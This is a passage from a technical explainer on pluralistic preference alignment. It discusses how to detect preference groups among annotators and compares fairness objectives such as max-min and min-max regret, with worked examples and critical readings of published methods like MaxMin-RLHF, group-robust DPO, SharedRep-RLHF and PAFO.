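PRISM has the richest profiles of its participants, who come from 75 countries but all wrote in English. They rated 68,371 answers from 21 models. Each person was supposed to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on their values and two on something controversial. Scores from different people are hard to compare, because one person may give 70 to an answer that someone else, who likes it just as much, gives 90. Turning each person's scores into comparisons between answers to the same prompt removes that difference.

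Community Alignment is better suited than PRISM to checking whether a group found by EM differs from the others in more than topic, because its shared prompts let a developer hold the topic constant. It also has a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with six in PRISM, and includes written reasons for 44 per cent of the judgements.

### Do demographics predict preferences?

Nationality, age and similar traits have predicted preferences poorly so far. Tuning a strong general reward model to one country's data hardly raised its accuracy. In the earlier experiment on how people describe objects, age and gender improved predictions far less than the groups found by EM did.

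In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's scores formed a single peak near the middle of the scales, with no separate clusters. This fits a continuous range of tastes, but it doesn't rule out groups. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned the two scales. If there were seven for each scale, chance alone would give each person's score an error of about 0.15, where scores run from 0 to 1. The scores of two equally large groups with averages of 0.35 and 0.65 would then merge into one peak.

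Imai and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model's preference margins varied considerably between education groups in both PRISM and Community Alignment, and tended to be lower for small groups. Lower margins could mean that the model serves those groups worse, or only that those groups choose longer answers. The margin is the difference in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, and longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so choosing longer answers would lower a group's margins unless the margin corrects for length.

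Demographics can be related to a group and still be useless for finding its members. Suppose that half of the hundred judges are under 40, and that 15 of these 50 prefer short answers, compared with 5 of the other 50. The preference for short answers is three times as common among the younger judges, but most judges in both age groups prefer long ones. The developer's best guess is therefore "long" for everyone, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the developer knows the judges' ages. If the developer sees each judge choose once between a long and a short answer, this rises to 90 per cent.

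A group can therefore be real without matching any demographic category. Even when a group does match one, researchers still need to check whether its members share preferences or only ask about similar things, because demographics are related to both.

### What a claimed group should pass

The basic check is whether the groups predict choices that weren't used to form them. The developer should leave out whole prompts, so the model can't succeed by remembering particular answers, and should compare the groups with a model in which all judges share one taste but differ in reliability. If that model predicts the new choices equally well, the evidence for a separate taste is weak. Better prediction alone doesn't establish a separate taste, since a mixture model also improved predictions about half-lives, where the extra orderings it found were errors.

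To test whether the difference lasts, a developer could ask some members of each group to judge a few pairs of answers again some weeks later, with the order reversed. If the groups are real, members should mostly repeat their choices, and they should choose accurate answers over plainly false ones as often as other people do.

The group should also be stable, both between runs of EM and across topics. To test the latter, a developer can form the groups using each person's comparisons on one set of topics, then check whether people in the same group also have similar preferences on other topics. A preference for short answers that appears only in programming questions may still matter, but it should not determine how the model answers questions about grief.

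Finally, members should recognise the group's preferences as their own. Asking them general questions is a poor test, because Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said in a survey they wanted from a chatbot and what they valued in conversations with one. A better test is a blind comparison, in which the developer shows members new answers from their own group's model and another group's, without saying which is which. If 15 of 20 members prefer their own group's answers, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random choices would produce a result at least that strong only about 2 per cent of the time. People outside the group should see the same answers, because if they prefer the group's answers just as often, its model may simply be better.

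## Once groups are found, how can a model serve the smaller ones?

A developer who has found groups can train a separate model for each one, or a single compromise model for everybody. Separate models can give every group what it likes best, but only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to. With a compromise model, the developer doesn't need to know this, but has to decide how much one group should give up for another.

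### Two definitions of a fair compromise

Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of people and group B 20 per cent, and a model can give one of four answers to a prompt. A group's regret is the reward it would get from the model that is best for it minus the reward it gets from a compromise model shared by both groups.

| Answer | A's reward | B's reward | Weighted average | Lower of the two rewards | A's regret | B's regret |
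|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

With separate models, group A gets answer a and group B gets answer b. A compromise model that maximises the weighted average gives everyone answer a, which is worth nothing to group B.

The max-min objective maximizes the worst-off group's reward, so it picks d. Compared with c, this raises B's reward by 0.5 and lowers A's by 3. Min-max regret minimizes the largest regret of any group, so it picks c, where that regret is 3.

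A language model can also vary its answers to the same prompt. The best mixture under max-min gives answer d eight-ninths of the time and answer b one-ninth of the time, so each group gets an average score of 3.56. The best mixture under min-max regret gives answer c two-thirds of the time and answer a the rest of the time, so each group has an average regret of 2.

These mixtures show how much weight each objective gives to B. The max-min mixture also maximises average reward in a population where B makes up 89 per cent of people, and the regret mixture does so where B makes up half. With the usual regularisation penalty, the minimax theorem implies that the max-min model is the one RLHF would produce for some other set of group weights, if the developer knew each group's rewards. Neither objective uses the groups' real shares, so B would have the same influence if it made up 2 per cent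 of the population.

### Where each group's zero lies

Max-min compares group A's rewards with group B's, but preference comparisons don't put the two groups' rewards on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of B's rewards leaves B's choice probabilities unchanged, but it can change the max-min answer.

| Added to all of B's rewards | Max-min picks | Min-max regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | b | c |
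| 0 | d | c |
| +5 | c | c |
| +10 | a | c |

Every row describes the same people making the same choices, but max-min can pick any of the four answers. Regret stays the same because the constant cancels when the developer subtracts one of B's rewards from another.

Min-max regret is the max-min objective with the reward from each group's own best model set to zero. Another option is to set each group's average reward from the reference model to zero, so that max-min maximises the smallest improvement over that model. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often, this also picks c, which improves on the reference by 1.75 for A and 0.38 for B.

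Regret still depends on the size of each group's reward gaps. Multiplying group B's rewards by ten would change the regret-based choice from c to d. The data determine these sizes only through how consistently people choose, which may not reflect how much they care.

Regret also depends on which answers are available. Adding a fifth answer worth 0 to A and 11 to B would raise B's regret for c from 1 to 8. The objective would then pick d instead of c, even though it doesn't pick the new answer. Under max-min, adding an answer never changes the ranking of the others.

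### Training for the worst-off group

The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm starts from the reward models fitted by its clustering step, so it needs no group labels. In each round, it estimates every group's average reward from the current language model, then takes a training step to increase the lowest group's reward minus the usual penalty. If the current model gives the four answers equally often, A's average is 5.25 and B's is 2.63, so the first step trains on B's reward. If later steps push A's average below B's, the algorithm switches to A's reward.

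Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on their three pairs of simulated groups with opposing tastes. The table shows win rates against the original model for max-min training and the pooled training described earlier, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
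| Pooled, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max-min beats the 10:1 pooled model by 12 points for the second group, which is the minority in the uneven mixtures. But the comparison is probably unfair, because the researchers appear to have trained the max-min reward models on evenly split users. The gain over the pooled model with equal groups is 4.3 points. With 50 prompts per pair, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the two results are independent. So the experiment shows that one model can serve both groups well when each has plenty of data, but not that max-min can do this when one group has a tenth as many users as the other.

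### Reweighting labelled groups

Developers who have group labels can skip the reward models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They add the group's name or number to each prompt, so one model can learn to answer groups differently. The method needs labels both during training and when the model answers.

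The algorithm gives each group a weight and alternates between updating the weights and the model. To update the weights, it multiplies each one by exp(step size × the group's loss), then rescales them to add up to one. It then trains the model with each group's loss multiplied by its weight. A correction for group size stops large groups from dominating just because the algorithm samples them more often.

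Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The first group's weight rises to 60 per cent after ten rounds and 88 per cent after fifty. In practice its loss should fall as its weight rises, which slows the shift. For models that are linear in fixed features, Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the models from T rounds are averaged, the worst-case loss of the result approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

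A group can have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, even when the model serves it well. If members of one group choose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, no model can get their average loss below 0.67. If members of another agree 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm may keep adding weight to the first group even though the model already predicts its members' choices as well as possible. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would avoid this, just as regret subtracts each group's best reward.

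Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with the language model Gemma-2B. Averaged over five runs, the worst-off country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training. The weights rose most for two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly before preference training. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they listed them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. The method therefore helps groups that are hard to predict, whether or not they are small.

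Each training comparison used a country's most common answer as the chosen one, so the data left out people who preferred other answers, and reweighting countries can't help them.

In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues tried weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. This did nearly as well as their method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the weighting made no difference, while their method lowered the worst group's loss. They acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

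### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues combine the group models from EM-DPO into a single model by min-max regret, which minimizes the largest regret of any group. They take each group's reward to be the one implied by its own model, so they need neither group labels nor separate reward models.

Optimising this directly would require generating new answers throughout training and keeping all K models in memory. They use a cheaper approximation:

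1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Weight each person by the average of the group weights, using the person's membership probabilities.
3. Train one model by DPO on everyone's comparisons with these weights.
4. Compute each group's regret, make its weight proportional to exp(step size × regret), and return to step 2.

Everyone has the same weight in the first round, so that round is ordinary pooled training. Group size still matters in later rounds because the weights apply to individuals. For group B to have as much total weight as A, each member of B needs four times the weight of a member of A. With a step size of 1, their regrets must differ by log 4, or about 1.4. The approximation therefore favours small groups less than the exact objective would.

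The table shows the regrets for the four countries in the survey experiment. The last row is for picking one of the four group models at random for each answer.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Random group model | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |

The largest regret falls from 3.18 to 1.73. It occurs in Mexico, which supplied 30 per cent of the users. Britain, the smallest group at 15 per cent, lost little under pooled training. In the experiment with simulated personalities, the largest regret is 3.44 for the new method, 17 per cent lower than the 4.14 for pooled DPO. Random choice gives 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues write that their method almost halves the regrets, which is true here when it is compared with random choice but not with pooled DPO.

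Regret leaves out the regularisation penalty, so a compromise model that has moved further from the reference model can beat a group's own model on that group's implied reward. The regret is then negative and counts as zero. Pakistan's regret is zero even with a randomly chosen model, so the other three models scored at least as well on average by Pakistan's implied reward as Pakistan's own model did. Either Pakistan's own model was far from the best for its group or the groups were not very distinct. The researchers also assume in deriving the method that EM-DPO has identified the groups correctly, and the regrets are less reliable if it has not.

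### When a small group has little data

Max-min training can protect a group only if the developer knows what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities that supplied 1 to 20 per cent of the data. The max-min model's reviews suited the minority less well as its share shrank, and the minority's score came close to the majority's only when that share was about 20 per cent.

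MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so a smaller group's model has less data to learn from. For linear rewards, the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. If a minority supplies 1 per cent of the data, its bound is about ten times as large as if it had supplied the whole dataset. If it supplies 20 per cent, the bound is about 2.2 times as large.

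The error depends on a group's number of comparisons, not its share of the total, so 20 per cent is not a general threshold. A group with 1 per cent of 100,000 comparisons has as much data as one with 20 per cent of 5,000. A developer can therefore also help a small group by collecting more feedback from its members.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's data to learn features that the groups share. Their reward model has a common layer that turns each answer into a few features, followed by a separate set of weights for each group. In the film-review task there are two shared features, and each group's weights add up to one, so the model has to learn only one number from the minority's own comparisons. A separate linear reward model on top of GPT-2 would have to learn 768. A developer has to know who belongs to which group to use the method, but the researchers note that the groups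 could come from the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF.

The test used artificial groups that shared one preference. In the film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 30 per cent weight to shortness and 70 per cent to positive sentiment. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

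| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Max-min with true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Shared features help most when the minority is small, as the argument predicts. But on mathematics, separate reward models (MaxMin-RLHF) do better when the minority is 15 or 20 per cent, so the paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms them is too strong. The mathematics scores are also odd, because MaxMin-RLHF does better with a minority of 1 per cent than with one of 5 or 10 per cent, and the shared method gets slightly worse as the minority grows. Differences between training runs may explain some of this.

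The theoretical guarantees are overstated. One gives every group an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That can't be true for a group with no comparisons, because the data would contain no evidence of how that group weights the shared features. According to another theorem, the method keeps a fixed advantage even as the data grow. This theorem assumes that every reward function in the model's range clearly separates the answers to some prompt, but the range includes the function that gives every answer a score of zero.

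A third result is that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal model spreads its answers most evenly. This can't hold in general, because adding 11 to all of B's rewards in the four-answer example makes A the worse-off group whatever answers the model gives, without changing either group's ideal model. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise that comparisons don't determine what constant to add to each group's rewards, and argue that assuming linear rewards settles it. That works only if no combination of features adds the same amount to every answer's reward, and even then the constant comes from the choice of features, not from people's feedback.

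Sharing data can still help a small group, but only if the group's preferences combine features that the larger groups' comparisons also reveal.

### Can one bad cluster decide the outcome?

Because neither objective uses group shares, a tiny or spurious cluster can have as much influence as a large one. Suppose clustering also returns a group of people who click almost at random, with fitted rewards of −0.9 for answer b and −1 for the other three. This group is the worst off whichever answer is chosen, so max-min picks b, which raises the group's reward by 0.1 but gives group A its least favourite answer.

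Min-max regret gives no weight to these people, because their regret is never above 0.1. It is more strongly affected by clusters with large reward gaps, which can arise by accident. If a cluster has few comparisons and they all favour the same kind of answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite unless the developer limits it. The cluster then appears to lose enormously from any compromise.

A developer can wait to include a cluster in the objective until it passes checks that its members share a lasting preference, and can limit the size of its fitted gaps. A minimum cluster size would be simpler but would exclude the people the method is supposed to protect. A better rule would be to require a minimum number of comparisons and collect more from any cluster that falls short.

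An objective can reasonably leave out group shares, because weighting each group's loss by its size would bring back much of the disadvantage that smaller groups face in pooled training.

### What the majority pays

In the four-answer example, moving from answer a to answer c lowers the reward for each member of A by as much as it raises the reward for each member of B. Since A has four times as many people, the average reward falls from 8 to 6.2. Moving from c to d gives B another 0.5 but lowers the average to 3.9.

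Chakraborty and colleagues defend max-min with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, that society should make the worst-off individual as well off as possible. Their algorithm compares group averages, though, and the worst-off individual may belong to the majority group. Someone who cares about total welfare would also object that a small gain for a few people can't justify an unlimited loss for many. Min-max regret partly addresses this objection, because it takes account of what the majority gives up.

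Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst case can be too conservative and reduce average performance. They offer a parameter for balancing worst-case and average performance. In the four-answer example, a model that gave equal weight to the average reward and the lower reward would select c.

In experiments so far, serving smaller groups has made results only slightly worse for the majority. In the max-min test, the first group did no worse than under pooled training. A compromise doesn't hurt the majority on prompts where all groups like the same answer, or where one answer can satisfy both, as a short, positive review does when one group wants short reviews and the other wants positive ones. Losses are more likely on prompts where the groups want opposite things, and these may not show up in average win rates.

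### Preferences that a developer should not serve

Some people may prefer answers that contain false medical advice or insult others. A reward model estimates only how much the judges like an answer, not how it affects anyone else, so a fairness objective could protect these preferences just as it would protect a preference for short answers.

Oh and colleagues try to limit this risk when they tune a reward model to one country. They weight each choice using the rewards from a general model. If the general model also gives the chosen answer the higher reward, the choice gets full weight. If it gives the rejected answer the higher reward, the weight falls as the gap between the two rewards grows. At their default setting, a gap of 2 reduces the weight to 0.14. They also drop choices that the general model already predicts. The table shows accuracy on held-out participants for the OpenAssistant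 model, averaged over seven countries.

| Tuning | All pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All data, reduced weight for disagreement | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtered data, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered data, reduced weight, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone teaches the model to contradict the general model, and its overall accuracy falls below chance. Reducing weights alone makes it less accurate on the choices that set the country apart. Combining them gains 1.3 points over ordinary tuning, but with the stronger Tülu 3 model, the best version gains only 0.1 points.

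Oh and colleagues stress that their weights measure disagreement, not harm. If the general model strongly favours long answers, someone who strongly prefers short ones loses influence just as someone who prefers abusive ones does. The method can't distinguish legitimate preferences from illegitimate ones, so it favours the general model's preferences by default.

A developer can make that decision separately by ruling out harmful answers for every group before looking for a compromise. Suppose the developer would never allow the fifth answer, worth 11 to B. If B's regret is still measured against that answer, the objective picks d instead of c, which compensates B for missing something it could never have had. The developer should therefore define each group's best model using only permitted answers. People can still disagree about which answers to rule out, but they can then argue about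 what the answers contain rather than how unusual a group's taste is.

### Personalisation instead of a compromise

Separate models avoid the compromise when people want opposite things. In the four-answer example, they give A 10 and B 4, compared with 7 and 3 from c. But a member of B who gets A's model receives nothing, so members of B do better on average with c if the developer assigns more than 25 per cent of them to the wrong model. For A the limit is 30 per cent. In the earlier EM example with four comparisons per person, assigning everyone to the likelier group misplaced 35 per cent of the minority.

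Personalisation also fails minorities if the model learns mostly from the majority. In *PAFO*, Zhao and colleagues tested several personalised models on their two simulated populations. Group preference optimisation, like variational preference learning, infers each person's taste from a few comparisons. It uses a separate network trained on many groups. The version marked "identity and history" receives a learned code for each user and some of that user's past choices.

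| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Identity and history | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
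| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The first two personalised models serve minorities no better than pooling does, apart from a 2-point gain in one case. Zhao and colleagues blame the training loss, which still adds up everyone's comparisons, so common preferences supply most of the signal.

PAFO uses the identity-and-history model and its minority-tuned copy as teachers for a single final model. The final model learns to reproduce the original model's reward gaps on majority comparisons and the copy's reward gaps on minority comparisons, while also learning from people's actual choices. Training requires group labels, but the trained model needs only a user's identity and history.

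PAFO raises minority accuracy by nearly 5 points over the identity-and-history model without lowering majority accuracy. This closes about a third of the gap to the minority-tuned copy. Giving minorities extra weight achieves more than half of PAFO's gain. It lowers majority accuracy by 2 points in DSP but doesn't lower it in Personal-LLM. All these users are simulated, and their tastes are more sharply divided than those of real annotators.

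The methods therefore differ in what a developer has to know:

| Method | Group labels for training | Needed when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | No | Nothing |
| EM-DPO with min-max regret | No | Nothing |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Yes, or groups from clustering | Nothing |
| Group robust preference optimisation | Yes | The user's group |
| Oh and colleagues' country models | Yes | The user's country |
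| PAFO | Yes | The user's identity and past choices |

Methods without labels still need data showing which comparisons came from the same person. Personalisation needs such data for every user, including people who never took part in training and may not want the developer to keep a record of their choices. Personalisation also can't help when many people read the same answer, such as a public notice.

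A developer can combine the two approaches by personalising only as evidence accumulates. Suppose the model gives each person the answer with the highest expected reward, given the probability that they belong to B. That is answer a below 50 per cent, c from 50 to about 86 per cent, d from about 86 to about 89 per cent, and b above that. A new user starts at 20 per cent, B's share of the population, so new members of B get a, their least favourite answer, until their choices raise the probability above 50 per cent. Starting everybody on c would give each new member of A 3 units less reward and each new member of B 3 units more.
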